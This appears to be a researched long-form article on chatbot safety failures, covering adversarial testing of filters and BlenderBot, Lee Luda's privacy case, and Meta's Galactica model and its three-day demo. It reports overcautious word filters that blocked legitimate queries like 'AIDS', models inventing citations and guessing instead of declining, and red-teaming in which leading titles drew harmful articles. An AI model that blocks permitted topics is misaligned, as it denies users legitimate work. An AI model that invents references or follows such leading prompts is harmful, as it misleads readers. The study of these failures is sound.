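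Training on the simpler messages helped much less. The researchers compared the programs by F1 score, which runs from 0 to 100 and falls when a filter misses offensive messages or flags harmless ones. On the messages from all three adversarial rounds, the program trained on those attacks scored 67.6, while one trained on the same number of ordinary offensive messages scored 41.8. However, training on the attacks lowered the score on the original Wikipedia comments from 83.3 to 78.0.

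In a fourth round, workers had to continue an existing conversation, and their average rose again to 2.89. The sentence "Yes, you should definitely do it!" is friendly on its own but harmful as an answer to "Should I hurt myself?" The filter's training data consisted of single messages and included no replies like that.

Xu and colleagues moved from testing filters to testing chatbots. Crowdworkers held 14-turn conversations with several chatbots and tried to goad them into unsafe replies. Other workers checked the safety ratings. The resulting 5,784 conversations contained 78,874 messages. About 40% were offensive, and a third of those came from the chatbots.

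The researchers used the conversations to train a filter that checks both the user's message and the chatbot's draft reply. If the filter flags either, the chatbot changes the subject to one of 1,087 safe topics. The researchers tested the system on 180 of the hostile conversations, with three people judging each reply. The chatbot alone, a version of Facebook's BlenderBot, gave acceptable replies 55% of the time. That rose to 87.2% with a filter trained on older data and to 94.4% with the filter trained on the new conversations. People found the filtered chatbot about as engaging as the original.

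The same chatbot looked much safer in friendly conversation. When the researchers gave it openings from polite small talk, an automatic filter flagged only 1.8% of its replies. The 45% figure came from a different kind of judge, but that difference is far too small to explain the gap. Stress tests like Tay's, which aimed at pleasant conversations, could have missed most of this chatbot's failures.

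Still, a failure rate of 5.6% is high for a public chatbot under attack. At that rate, Tay would have posted about 5,400 unsafe replies in its 16 hours if every message it received had been as hostile as those in the test. Real attackers may also do better than the crowdworkers, who became more successful the longer they talked to a chatbot and the more often they did the task. The crowdworkers had 14 turns and no audience, while Tay's users had most of a day and could copy each other's tricks. The filter also changed the subject, as Zo had, so someone who mentioned a painful subject could get a safe but unkind suggestion to talk about paddleboarding.

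Google gave crowdworkers similar instructions for its own chatbot model, and *LaMDA* (2022) reproduces them. Workers were to try to provoke an unsafe reply in every exchange, and to move on if ten exchanges produced none.

Despite these methods, Meta, Facebook's parent company, was embarrassed again in August 2022, when it opened a public demo of BlenderBot 3. Meyer (2022) reported in *It is painful to see some of these offensive responses* that the chatbot gave offensive and sometimes antisemitic replies almost at once. Meta defended its decision to launch the demo, and in November it opened Galactica.

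### Lee Luda, a withdrawal that reached the data

Reporters compared the South Korean chatbot Lee Luda, also written Iruda, to Tay. Scatter Lab, a Seoul startup, launched it on Facebook Messenger on 23 December 2020 with the personality of a 20-year-old student. It attracted more than 750,000 users in three weeks, over 80% of them teenagers, according to The Korea Times (2021). Some users drew it into sexual conversations, and it made hateful remarks about lesbians, disabled people and others. The Korea Herald's *CEO says controversial AI chatbot 'Luda' will socialize in time* (2021) reported that Scatter Lab's chief executive, Kim Jong-youn, at first argued that Luda needed time to learn to socialise, as people do. The company apologised and suspended the chatbot on 11 January 2021.

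Scatter Lab had tested Luda for six months with about 2,000 people and banned the offensive words that came up, so insults that no tester used were not banned. Kim later admitted in *Lee Lu-da 2.0* (채, 2021), an interview about the planned relaunch, that these measures had been insufficient for a chatbot that went on to talk to 820,000 people.

Outsiders learned far more about Luda than about Tay because South Korea's data protection regulator investigated it. Future of Privacy Forum's *South Korea* summarises the regulator's April 2021 decision. Scatter Lab had trained Luda on about 9.4 billion private messages from 600,000 users of its other apps, one of which analysed couples' chats for signs of affection. Luda drew its replies from 100 million messages written by women in their twenties. The regulator found that these users had not given explicit consent and fined the company 103.3 million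 won, about $92,900.

Complaints about privacy forced Scatter Lab to go further than Microsoft had. It first offered to delete personal data only for users who asked, according to Cho's *Apology from 'Iruda' Developer After 5 Days of Controversy*. Days later it promised to discard Luda's whole database and the model trained on it once the investigation ended, The Korea Times reported in *AI developer to discard data used in controversial 'female' chatbot* (2021). By August 2021 it said it had erased the data. The old Luda then no longer existed, so the company could not have switched it back on by accident, as Microsoft did with Tay.

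But the company could delete only its own copies. From October 2019 to January 2021, it had also published models on GitHub, a site for sharing code, along with 1,431 private messages containing 22 first names and 34 locations. Anyone could have downloaded them during that time.

Scatter Lab kept its promise to bring Luda back. Lee's *Controversial AI 'Iruda' on Discriminatory Remarks... Returns After Receiving Better Training*, in Asia Economy, reported that the company would relaunch the chatbot on its own platform on 27 October 2022. The new Luda composed its sentences instead of repeating ones people had written. The company had also replaced personal details in the training data and added a program to detect abusive users, who would face penalties. Scatter Lab has since counted about 2 million users and more than a billion conversations.

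In June 2025, long after the first Luda was deleted, a Seoul court ordered Scatter Lab to pay up to 400,000 won each to plaintiffs whose messages had trained the chatbot, and the company appealed, according to Hogan Lovells' *Class Action Plaintiffs v. Scatter Lab*.

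## Galactica: how the model worked and what Meta's own tests showed

Tay, Zo and Lee Luda all drew on text that ordinary people had written to each other, and all three produced offensive replies. The Meta researchers who built Galactica avoided such text almost entirely. Taylor and colleagues point out that social media conversations made up half the training text of PaLM, a large Google model from the same year, and they expected those conversations to be of limited use for science. They wanted to find out whether a large language model could learn from a smaller, carefully chosen collection.

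### The training text and the five models

Scientific papers made up 83% of the 106 billion tokens in Galactica's training data. About 7% was computer code, and another 6.5% came from encyclopedias, textbooks and similar works. The rest came mainly from databases of chemicals and proteins, filtered web pages and examples of tasks.

The collection held only the abstracts of about 40 million of its 48 million papers, because the researchers used full texts only when they were openly available. They also filtered one of their largest sources, leaving out rarely cited journals and, over concerns about quality, whole fields including psychology, economics and history.

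The team trained five models on this text, with 125 million, 1.3 billion, 6.7 billion, 30 billion and 120 billion weights. *Galactica’s dis-assemblage* (Chartier-Edwards, Grenier and Goujon, 2025), a critical study of the project, mentions six models in its abstract, but Meta's paper lists five. Training the largest took 128 servers with high-end graphics processors. The team limited its size so that one such server could run it, which put it within reach of many university laboratories.

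Meta trained Galactica on 450 billion tokens, a little more than four passes through its training text. Earlier research had suggested that repetition could harm a model, which may memorise passages instead of learning general patterns. To check for this, the researchers measured how well each model predicted text they had kept out of the training. The predictions improved through four passes, but the largest model's began to worsen at the start of the fifth, and the team stopped training.

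The researchers also put special markers around content such as chemical formulas, protein sequences and citations. Another pair of markers enclosed step-by-step working. A language model does a fixed amount of calculation for each token, so it tends to fail at problems with several steps unless it writes the steps down. One example in the paper asks how much extra force it takes to lift a 35-millimetre needle off the surface of water. Between the markers, Galactica writes down the formula for surface tension, rearranges it and inserts the numbers. It then writes a short program for the final multiplication, because an ordinary computer does arithmetic more reliably than a language model. The team left this last feature switched off in its tests.

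Writing out its working still raised the largest model's score on a set of multiple-choice mathematics questions from 35.8% to 41.3%. Chinchilla, a model from Google's sister company DeepMind, scored 35.7%.

### How Galactica wrote a reference

Scientific papers usually cite other papers with a number or a name and a year. In Galactica's training text, the team replaced each citation with the cited paper's title and an author's surname, between an opening and a closing marker. After a mention of long short-term memory, a type of neural network, the text between the markers would read "Long Short-Term Memory, Hochreiter". The model learned from millions of papers which titles tend to follow which sentences.

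To get a reference from Galactica, a user gives it text that ends with the opening reference marker. The model then generates a title, a surname and the closing marker token by token, as it does any other text. It does not look anything up and has no list of papers to search.

Suppose the text is about how honeybees find their way home. Many titles on that subject begin with "Visual", often followed by "landmarks" or "navigation". After "Visual landmarks", "in honeybee homing" would fit well, and a likely author is someone who has published a lot about bees. Each step is reasonable, but there may be no paper called "Visual landmarks in honeybee homing". The reference would still look right to most readers because the title uses the field's vocabulary and the author exists.

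This is much less likely to happen with a famous paper. If thousands of training documents contain the same title, its first two or three words make the rest almost certain. A title that occurred only once has far less influence on what the model writes.

Taylor and colleagues measured this effect while deciding how to represent citations. They trained two versions of the 6.7-billion-parameter model, one that cited papers by title and one that cited them by a code of letters and digits. They asked both for the papers that introduced 1,705 machine learning methods and sorted the wrong answers into "hallucinated" and "incorrect", presumably meaning papers that do not exist and real papers that were not the right ones.

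| Format | Times the dataset cites the right paper | Correct | Invented paper | Real but wrong paper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Titles | Once | 13.8% | 54.5% | 31.7% |
| Titles | 10 to 24 | 43.0% | 15.8% | 41.2% |
| Titles | 100 to 499 | 64.6% | 8.3% | 27.1% |
| Titles | 500 or more | 78.6% | 0.0% | 21.4% |
| Codes | Once | 1.8% | 3.5% | 94.7% |
| Codes | 500 or more | 78.6% | 0.0% | 21.4% |

The version that wrote titles invented more than half of its answers about the most obscure papers. The version that wrote codes rarely invented anything, but it was hardly ever right about those papers. The team chose titles because they were more accurate overall, and acknowledged that they were "more prone to hallucination error at lower scales", meaning in the smaller models.

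Citing papers by title rather than by code also made mistakes harder for users to notice. A wrong code nearly always leads to a real paper on another subject, which anyone who opens it will recognize as a mistake. An invented title fits the sentence it supports because the model derived it from that sentence. A program could catch most invented titles by checking them against a catalogue of existing papers, but it would miss real papers that don't support the claim.

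The paper does not give the same breakdown for the 120-billion-parameter model. Larger models were more accurate in every citation test, so this model probably invented fewer references than the table shows, but the published results are not enough to calculate how many fewer.

### Galactica against search engines

The researchers gave the largest model three citation tests. For the first, they collected 644 concepts from machine learning, each with the paper that had introduced it. They prompted Galactica with a sentence such as "In this paper we use ResNet method" (ResNet is a design for image recognition programs), followed by the opening citation marker. The largest model named the right paper in 51.9% of cases, compared with 7.0% for the smallest.

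For comparison, the team built search engines over the same references. One matched keywords in titles, abstracts and snippets of text that cited each paper, and found the right paper in 30.9% of cases. Another used a neural network to find papers with a similar meaning, but reached only 27.6% even after training on 10 million examples of the task. The gap between Galactica and the keyword search was wider in a second test, which used 110 concepts from other sciences. Galactica scored 69.1% and the keyword search scored 17.3%.

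The third test was closer to what a scientist does while writing. The researchers took 1,869 passages from papers excluded from Galactica's training data, cut each one off just before a citation, and had the model supply the reference. It named the paper originally cited in 36.6% of cases, compared with 8.2% for the best search engine tested.

The test counts only the author's own citation as correct, although several papers can often support the same statement. An author who writes that sleep loss impairs memory might cite the original experiment, a later and larger one, or a review of the subject. The other 63.4% of Galactica's answers will therefore include some good alternatives, some real papers that have nothing to do with the statement, and some papers that do not exist. The Galactica paper does not report the proportions.

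Galactica also favoured papers that were already popular. The team compared how often the dataset cited the papers that authors had chosen with how often it cited the papers that Galactica chose. They measured the gap with the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance, which is the largest difference between the two groups in the share of papers at or below any given number of citations. The distance shrank as the models grew, but some of the bias remained in the largest. A scientist who relied on such a tool would see well-known papers even more often and might miss an obscure one that mattered. Chartier-Edwards and colleagues argue more broadly that if language models order scientific information too tightly, researchers will make fewer of the chance finds that discoveries often depend on.

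### Why the best score was not good enough

Imagine that a student asks Galactica for a short text on five machine-learning concepts, with a reference to the paper that introduced each. If the model is right 51.9% of the time and its errors are independent of each other, the chance that all five references are correct is

0.519 × 0.519 × 0.519 × 0.519 × 0.519 = 0.519⁵ ≈ 0.038,

or about 4%. For the keyword search, the same calculation gives 0.309⁵, or about 0.3%. Galactica is therefore some 13 times as likely as its best rival to get the whole list right, and it still gets at least one reference wrong in 96 texts out of 100. To produce a faultless list 95% of the time, a model would have to be right about 99% of the time on each reference.

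The errors are probably not independent. A text about five famous methods would contain fewer mistakes than one about five obscure ones, so correct and incorrect references would tend to cluster in different texts, and more than 4% of texts might be free of errors. A text with five references would still contain about 2.4 wrong ones on average.

The comparison with search engines also does not distinguish between kinds of mistakes. In these tests, a search engine that returned an irrelevant paper and a model that made one up both scored zero. A person using a search engine can look at the real paper and see that it is no help, but a person using Galactica gets a reference that looks exactly right and has to search for it to find out that it does not exist. The student in the example would have to check all five references because nothing in the text shows which ones are correct.

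On other tests, Galactica also outscored earlier models but still made many errors. The researchers gave it the names of 434 well-known equations and checked its answers by hand. It got 68.2% right, compared with 49.0% for OpenAI's GPT-3, but only 52.5% in statistics and 36.4% in economics. On PubMedQA, a test with questions about medical research, Galactica set a record of 77.6%, although its training text had included practice questions from the same collection.

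The paper's appendix includes samples of the model's writing, among them part of a survey article on self-supervised learning, a way of training programs on unlabelled data. The survey reads smoothly and has the usual headings, but it cites "Caruana, 2017" for multi-task learning, a method the computer scientist Rich Caruana had described 20 years earlier. A specialist would notice the date, but a student new to the field would not.

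### Tests for truthfulness, toxicity and stereotypes

TruthfulQA tests whether language models repeat common falsehoods, using 817 questions on health, law, finance and other subjects. In the version the Galactica team used, a model must choose the one true answer over several false ones. The largest Galactica model chose correctly on 26% of the questions. OPT, an earlier Meta model trained on general text, scored 21%, and BLOOM, from an international group of researchers, scored 19%.

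Galactica again came first, but almost three-quarters of its answers were wrong. Taylor and colleagues called the result low and concluded that bad training data could not be the only reason language models do poorly on this test. The finding was awkward for a project built on carefully chosen data. A model can learn from accurate papers and still combine their contents into false statements, just as it combines words into false titles.

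Careful selection seems to have helped more with offensive language. The researchers took 5,000 sentence openings, some of them already hostile, and had Galactica write 25 continuations of 20 tokens for each. A program then rated how toxic the continuations sounded. Galactica's were much less toxic than those of other models, even after hostile openings.

To test for stereotypes, the team used 1,508 pairs of sentences, one more stereotyped than the other, and recorded which one the model rated as more probable. An unbiased model would prefer the stereotyped sentence 50% of the time. Galactica did so 60.5% of the time, compared with 67.2% for GPT-3 and 69.5% for OPT. But it did worse than both on stereotypes about age, and slightly worse than GPT-3 on those about sexual orientation. The team attributed the good overall result to the training text, since scientific papers contain less discriminatory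 language than internet forums.

Galactica therefore looked safer than its rivals on the faults that had led to Tay's withdrawal. But the tests were automatic, and nobody was trying to make the model fail. BlenderBot had looked far safer in small talk than when people tried to provoke it. Twenty tokens is also only about fifteen words, whereas a request for an encyclopedia article in favour of a harmful idea could produce pages of calm, academic prose. A toxicity detector might find nothing wrong with them.

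### A "new interface for science" that still needed checking

Taylor and colleagues wrote in the abstract of the Galactica paper that their results showed the potential of language models as "a new interface for science". In the introduction, they said they believed such a model would be the next way for people to access scientific knowledge. While writing the paper, they used Galactica to suggest missing citations and topics and to help with the abstract and conclusion.

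Near the end of the same paper, the researchers wrote that language models need some way to assure users that what they write is "correct and factual", and that developing one was critical for production applications, meaning finished products that people rely on. They said the model "likely requires augmentation" before production use because of its bias towards popular papers. They advised against using it for general knowledge outside science, and saw a strong case for combining it with a search system so that it could retrieve details it had not stored reliably.

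The claim is consistent with the cautions because it is about what such models might become, while the cautions are about the model Meta had. Someone who read the whole paper would have understood that Galactica could suggest references and drafts for an expert to check. Meta's researchers used it this way on their own paper, and they knew the literature well enough to reject bad suggestions.

The reason for the advice about production applied just as much to the public demo, even if Meta could reasonably have called the demo a research trial and not a product. Visitors to a website are less able than Meta's researchers to recognise a false reference, and there was still no check on accuracy. Chartier-Edwards and colleagues contrast the company's promotional language with the model's "abysmal outputs". The test results suggest a milder judgement of the model itself, which beat its competitors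 on most of what Meta measured. Meta's mistake was to offer it for tasks that required far higher accuracy than its own researchers had found.

### Hallucination in late 2026

Newer models know far more than Galactica did, but many of them still give false answers when they could admit that they do not know. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, measures this with 3,000 questions on subjects such as law, health, business and software. The results page, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, defines the hallucination rate as

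wrong answers ÷ (wrong answers + partly correct answers + questions not attempted).

The rate therefore ignores every question that the model answers correctly. Suppose two models each get 2,000 of the 3,000 questions right. If one gives 590 wrong answers on the remaining 1,000 and the other gives 40, their hallucination rates are 59% and 4%. Leaving partly correct answers aside, 23% of the first model's answers would be false, compared with 2% of the second's.

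Real models differ by about that much. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) reported rates in October 2026 of 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. In November, its *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reported 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol.

More capable models do not always guess less. Huxiu's *Gemini 4 Carbon能给谷歌挽尊吗？* (2026), a Chinese news report, notes that Carbon scored nine points higher than Argon on a general index of ability, while its hallucination rate rose from 4% to 11%. A low rate is also not enough to make a model useful. LFM3-1.7B has one of the lowest rates, 8%, but it has a tiny fraction of Galactica's 120 billion weights, and a model that small probably achieves this by declining a great many questions.

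Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 has the best accuracy on the test, at 79%. It also has the best net score, 67 on a scale from −100 to 100 that rewards correct answers and penalises wrong ones. If the net score is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, Fable answers about 12% of all questions wrongly. That is more than half of the 21% it does not get right, so it often guesses when it doesn't know the answer, but there are relatively few such questions.

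Progress over the past year has still been fast. In late 2025, The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* reported that only 4 of 40 models had a net score above zero on the first version of the test, and the best reached 13. Artificial Analysis has since made the test harder by removing questions that had become too easy.

Galactica was never given this test, but the formula can be applied to the 6.7-billion-parameter model's answers about machine-learning methods. Each answer cited the correct paper, a real but wrong one or an invented one, and none declined, so the model's hallucination rate would be 100%. The comparison is a little unfair because the researchers gave the model no way to decline. The citation format didn't allow it either, since an opening marker in the training text always began a reference.

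## November 2022: the three days of the Galactica demo

### Tuesday: promises and small print

Papers with Code, Meta's website for machine-learning research, announced the Galactica demo at about 16:00 UTC on Tuesday 15 November 2022. In the post, reproduced by Greene (2022), it described a model that could summarise academic literature, solve maths problems, write wiki articles and scientific code, and annotate molecules and proteins. LeCun went further, writing that anyone could type in a text and Galactica would "generate a paper with relevant references, formulas, and everything", according to MIT Technology Review's *Why Meta’s latest large language model only survived three days online* (2022).

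Visitors to the site typed a title or a question and got back a document. Ars Technica's *New Meta AI demo writes racist and inaccurate scientific literature, gets pulled* (2022) lists literature reviews, wiki articles, lecture notes and answers to questions among the site's examples. Meta presented the demo as a new interface to "what we know about the universe".

Meta's warnings were just as plain. Under every text, Meta warned that the output might be unreliable and that language models tend to hallucinate, according to AI Business' *Meta’s Galactica AI Criticized as ‘Dangerous’ for Science*. Gizmodo's *Meta AI Bot Contributed to Fake Research and Nonsense Before Being Pulled* quotes a page on the model's limitations, where Meta offered "no guarantees for truthful or reliable output", even from large models trained on good data. Meta advised users to verify what they read, since the text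 could look authentic and confident and still be wrong. But the warning under each text was the same for good and bad output, so it could not help users tell which was which.

The first complaints came the same day. A user named Janosch Ortmann sent LeCun a screenshot and said he was not sure the system was ready yet. The post's number, preserved in the *Zulip Chat Archive*, dates it to less than six hours after the launch. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and well-known critic of this kind of AI, also complained on his blog. In *A Few Words About Bullshit*, he named David Chapman, who has a doctorate in AI, as perhaps the first to point out the problem. Chapman had got Galactica to write about bears in space.

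Chapman's harmless provocation worked because Galactica was a base model, and an encyclopedia article titled "Bears in space" normally discusses bears in space rather than beginning by explaining that its subject does not exist. Lambert recalled a related quirk in *Interviewing Ross Taylor on LLM reasoning, Llama fine-tuning, Galactica, agents*, a 2024 conversation with the Galactica paper's lead author. Galactica failed if someone just asked it for a poem about a sad goldfish, but did a great job if the request looked like a document heading.

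Galactica could produce offensive text without obvious provocation. Gizmodo reports that within hours of the launch, a user posted its response to a request about linguistic prejudice, an ordinary topic in linguistics. The response was itself prejudiced, claiming that Black people "don't have a language of their own" and that immigrants speak the same language as the country they move to. Neither claim contains a slur or a swear word, so Meta's toxicity test might well have missed both. However, Gizmodo does not give the exact wording of the request, and the user may have asked a leading question.

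### Wednesday and Thursday: specialists test their own fields

On Wednesday Dan Elton mocked the project's logic in a post that The Decoder's *Danger to science* (2022) reproduces. He wrote that researchers were drowning in papers, so Meta had built a model that produced limitless plausible text that might contain serious mistakes.

Mathematicians who use the proof-checking program Lean were comparing Galactica's results in their chat forum. On Thursday Johan Commelin entered "Liquid Tensor Experiment", the name of a project in which he and other mathematicians had used Lean to check a difficult theorem. Galactica returned an article about an Xbox 360 video game whose hero was an alien called Rex. According to the article, the game came out in July 2007 and was the first to use Kinect, a motion sensor that Microsoft did not sell until 2010.

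Commelin knew the right answer and was testing the model, but a student who had heard the name and wanted to know what it meant would have typed the same three words.

Few readers would mistake Rex for mathematics. Commelin's other example was harder to spot. He asked for Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean. According to the theorem, if *n* is a whole number greater than 2, no positive whole numbers *a*, *b* and *c* satisfy *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* = *cⁿ*. Galactica announced that it would define the theorem for odd prime numbers *p*, and wrote in tidy code:

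if *p* divides *aᵖ* + *bᵖ* − *cᵖ*, then *p* divides *a*, *b* or *c*.

This is a different statement, and it is false, although the letters and powers look right. When *p* = 3, *a* = 1, *b* = 1 and *c* = 2, the expression 1³ + 1³ − 2³ equals −6, which is divisible by 3, but none of *a*, *b* and *c* is. A mathematician would soon notice the error, but someone who had asked Galactica because they did not know how to write the theorem in Lean probably would not.

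Michael Black also published his thread on Thursday. He had sincerely asked Galactica how to estimate a realistic 3D avatar of a clothed person from a single image or video, a subject he knew. AI Business reports that Galactica offered him a paper, with a code repository, by Albert Pumarola, a real researcher at Meta, but neither the paper nor the repository existed. In another case, Galactica gave Black the abstract of a paper that Thiemo Alldieck, a researcher at Google, had never written.

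Taylor told Lambert that one of the demo's settings had made false citations more common. To get better prose, the team had raised the *temperature* to 0.7. Temperature controls how often a language model departs from the most probable next token. At a temperature of 0, the program always takes the most probable one. At higher temperatures it draws a token at random, and the chance of each token is proportional to

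*p*^(1/*T*),

where *p* is the probability the model gives that token and *T* is the temperature. Suppose that, partway through the title of a real paper, the model gives the correct next word a probability of 0.6 and two wrong words 0.3 and 0.1. At a temperature of 0, it writes the correct word every time. At 0.7, it does so about 69% of the time. If the title contains three such points, the chance of getting past all of them is 0.69³, or about a third. One wrong turn can be enough to produce a title that nobody has ever used.

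Taylor thinks people wrongly concluded from the demo that citation by a language model does not work. The setting he describes explains only part of what users saw. The citations were often wrong in Meta's own tests too, and the article about the video game had nothing to do with citations.

Unlike Black, Greene tried to get the worst text he could. He obtained articles on the benefits of suicide, of antisemitism, of being white and of eating crushed glass. The last recommended glass for weight loss because it supplies "dietary silicon". Each title already contained its conclusion, so a base model would naturally continue with a list of benefits. Greene worried that, because silicon does occur in food, a reader who looked up the term would find genuine research on it and might then take the rest more seriously.

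All these examples came from people who chose what to post, and nobody counted how often the demo got things right. Ars Technica mentions users who found it promising and useful. Miles Cranmer, a Princeton astrophysicist quoted by MIT Technology Review, was excited about where the technology was heading but advised people never to trust the output or copy it verbatim. Greene's statement that everything Galactica wrote was demonstrably wrong is an overstatement, because it answered many of Meta's test questions correctly.

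The specialists' reports deserve more weight because the specialists checked the answers and did not have to search for bad ones. Black found every answer wrong or biased. Marcus judged that 85% of an article about himself was false. Snoswell and Burgess (2022) report in *The Galactica AI model was trained on scientific knowledge* that they asked Galactica to explain concepts from their own research, and it used the right buzzwords but got the details wrong, for example by mixing two related algorithms. Galactica could make these errors and still score fairly well on tests, because a test question needs one correct answer, while an article contains many statements that could be wrong.

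### The filter and the closure

Galactica produced no article for some requests. MIT Technology Review reports that users who entered "racism" or "AIDS" received a message that their query had not passed the content filters, with a reminder that this was a scientific language model. A doctor who worked on AIDS, which is among the most studied diseases in the world, could fairly take the reminder as an insult. Vice reports that Willie Agnew, a computer science researcher, had the same trouble with "queer theory". The filters did not block Greene's request about the benefits of antisemitism.

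Like Zo's filter, Galactica's evidently checked for particular words. Taylor confirmed to Lambert that the team had blocked some words, and said that this caused its own backlash. Tay also gave its prepared answer about Eric Garner regardless of what the user meant, but that reply was at least polite, whereas Galactica's filter treated whole fields of research as unscientific.

Papers with Code announced the pause at about 15:05 UTC on Thursday 17 November, which was early morning in California and agrees with Vice's report. LeCun published his sarcastic post about casual misuse a little over two hours later. MIT Technology Review dates that post to three days after the launch, but the post's ID number indicates the same Thursday.

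### What the scientists objected to

Black was mainly worried about the scientific record. He expected Galactica's text to end up in papers submitted to journals, where it would be hard to detect. Pumarola and Alldieck would then receive citations for work they had not done, and later authors would copy those citations into their own papers. Meta's warning would not accompany text copied from the website, and Black did not think it was enough. He compared the release to opening Pandora's box, since nobody would be able to "stuff the text back in".

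Marcus was more concerned about quantity. He feared a "tipping point" in the flow of misinformation, and expected students to use Galactica to fool their teachers. He thought the output was so troublesome because it mixed truth and falsehood too finely for readers to separate them. Simon Greenhill, one of many academics whose reactions The Algorithmic Bridge collected, called Galactica a great service to paper mills, businesses that sell fraudulent research papers. Snoswell and Burgess added that the scientists who review papers for journals are already short of time.

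Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, objected on principle, arguing that a language model has information only about how words are distributed in its training text, and no access to truth. Earlier in 2022, she and her colleague Chirag Shah had criticised the idea of replacing search engines with language models. They wrote that people look for information with many different goals, and that a search system should help them explore and make sense of it instead of just giving them an answer. A more accurate Galactica would have partly satisfied Black but not Bender, because her objection does not depend on how often the model is wrong.

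Other critics objected mostly to how Meta had presented the model. Carl Bergstrom, a biologist who studies how information spreads, complained that Galactica "pretends to be a portal to knowledge". Mark Riedl, an AI professor at Georgia Tech, suggested not naming a model after the Encyclopedia Galactica, Isaac Asimov's fictional compendium of all knowledge, unless people could trust it. Vincent Conitzer, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon, told The Daily Beast, in remarks that Gizmodo repeats, that such a system could have good uses despite its flaws. He thought Meta should have done serious user studies first, drawn attention to the good uses and been open about the bad ones. Meta could have addressed most of this criticism without changing the model, for instance by offering it to scientists as a tool for suggesting references.

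LeCun defended Galactica as a demo, not a finished product. He described it as a convenience for people who do their own thinking, much like a driving assistant in a car. When Greene complained about the offensive articles, LeCun referred him to the section on toxicity and bias in the Galactica paper. A Meta spokesperson called the model a research experiment and "not a source of truth".

The comparison with a car works only for some users. A driver can notice when the assistant steers towards a ditch, and a specialist can spot errors in a paragraph about their own field in much the same way. But Meta had advertised summaries, lecture notes and encyclopedia articles, which people read mostly to learn things they do not yet know. Snoswell and Burgess wrote that a tool for explaining things has no use if only an expert can check the explanation. They thought Galactica could at best be a fancy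 autocomplete for people who were already competent.

### Why the team launched the demo

In November 2023, Taylor gave his account of the launch in a statement that Willison (2023) reproduced on his blog. He wrote that the team of eight that built Galactica was about a tenth the size of other language model teams at the time. They were overstretched and had "lost situational awareness" when they released a base model "without checks". They knew what critics might say but overlooked the obvious because of their workload. He said they had acted in good faith, expecting that they could share the model "warts and all" as long as the demo carried four disclaimers about hallucination.

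Taylor explained that the team also wanted to learn what scientists would ask a language model, so that it could use those questions to train later models to follow instructions. Meta made a similar point in its defence, saying that the releases of Galactica and BlenderBot had both produced feedback that would improve future output (Fortune, 2023). It is unclear how useful Galactica's feedback was, since the team wanted normal scientific questions and many of the ones it received were about things like bears in space. Taylor called the demo a "free goal" for journalists, who tried it on subjects it was not made for.

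In the interview with Lambert a year later, Taylor made the launch sound more deliberate. He said that language models were not a priority at Meta, and that his small team was competing with perhaps 200 people at OpenAI and wanted to be first. The team knew that a demo might be premature and that people might not be ready for one, especially from Meta, but thought this was the quickest way to collect prompts and catch up. He said they had probably taken far more risk than they should have.

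The two versions differ on whether the team overlooked the danger or accepted it. They may describe different decisions, since launching early was apparently a choice, while the missing checks were a result of overwork. "Without checks" cannot be literally true, because the team had installed the word filter and run the toxicity and stereotype tests reported in its paper. Taylor most likely meant that nobody had tried out the demo as the public would.

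Joelle Pineau told VentureBeat that Galactica was "absolutely a research project" and that Meta had released it in a low-key way, by putting it on GitHub while a researcher tweeted about it. She said people suddenly expected a product that would write their papers, which Meta had never intended. Meta had "probably misjudged" these expectations, she said, and should have published a guide to responsible use with the model.

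People probably got the wrong idea from Meta itself. LeCun, the company's best-known scientist, had promised on the first day that Galactica would generate a paper. Taylor told Lambert that the team had "immediate product integrations" in mind and had reached an agreement with Overleaf, an online editor in which many scientists write their papers. Galactica was to become a "co-pilot" there and supply citations on request. Yet the Meta spokesperson had said in November 2022 that there were "no product plans". The agreement may have been the team's own project rather than company policy, but Galactica's makers clearly intended it partly as a tool for writing papers.

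### Why the demo closed

Pineau said a year after the event that Meta had closed the demo so that people would not be misled into using it. Within days of the closure, LeCun had said that the team took the demo down because its members were "so distraught by the vitriol on Twitter". In early 2023, according to The Decoder's *Meta's AI chief Yann LeCun calls ChatGPT "not particularly innovative"*, he added that the team alone had made the decision, to protect its members' mental health, without interference from management or the public relations department. He blamed "knee-jerk prophecies of impending doom" and prejudice against Meta.

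All three insiders attribute the closure to the public's reaction, and none mentions a technical breakdown, a legal order or a particular person who came to harm. Pineau says the closure was meant to protect users, while LeCun says it was meant to protect the people who had built the model. A tired team could have had both reasons. But LeCun was still telling critics that the demo was harmless after it had closed, which would be odd if he believed Meta had closed it because it misled people. The notice that Papers with Code posted on the day of the closure thanks users for their feedback but gives no reason.

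Pineau and Taylor both admitted mistakes in the launch, whereas LeCun blamed the reaction. Taylor's position was between the other two, since he also called the criticism "obviously overblown". He described the experience as traumatising, which supports LeCun's description of a team under strain. He also doubted that a better model would have changed the outcome, because many people still distrusted Meta over the 2016 US election.

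Taylor is the only one of the three who has suggested that the public explanations are incomplete. He told Lambert that he was not sure he could talk about the story behind the demo's closure, and that people would be shocked if they knew "the true reasons". If the team had made the decision alone, and only to get some peace, it is not obvious why its leader would need to keep quiet two years later. He may have been protecting a colleague, or bound by an agreement with Meta, which he had since left.

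## After the demo closed: copies of the model, Llama, ChatGPT and the critics' forecasts

Meta closed the Galactica demo on Thursday, 17 November 2022. It had also posted the model's weights on Hugging Face, where visitors can try many models in a text box on the model's page. A staff member disabled the text box for the largest version the next day, according to the change log for Hugging Face's *galactica-120b* (2022), but the files stayed up.

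Copies of Galactica were still online in July 2026. Hugging Face's page *GALACTICA 120 B (huge)* showed 701 downloads over the previous month, far fewer than the 3 million a month for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, but Galactica was almost four years old. PyPI, a library of Python programs, still offers the software for loading the model. Microsoft, which withdrew Tay, lists the smallest version of Galactica in its Azure cloud catalogue as *facebook-galactica-125m*.

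### Why Meta could not have recalled it

Meta published the weights under a Creative Commons licence that lets anyone copy, share and adapt them for non-commercial purposes. The licence, reproduced in SPDX's *Creative Commons Attribution Non Commercial 4.0 International*, makes this permission "irrevocable" and automatically extends the original owner's offer to everyone who receives a copy. If Meta deleted its page, someone who later got the files from a friend would have the same right to use them as someone who downloaded them in 2022. Meta could act against a business that sold the model, but not against people who keep to the terms.

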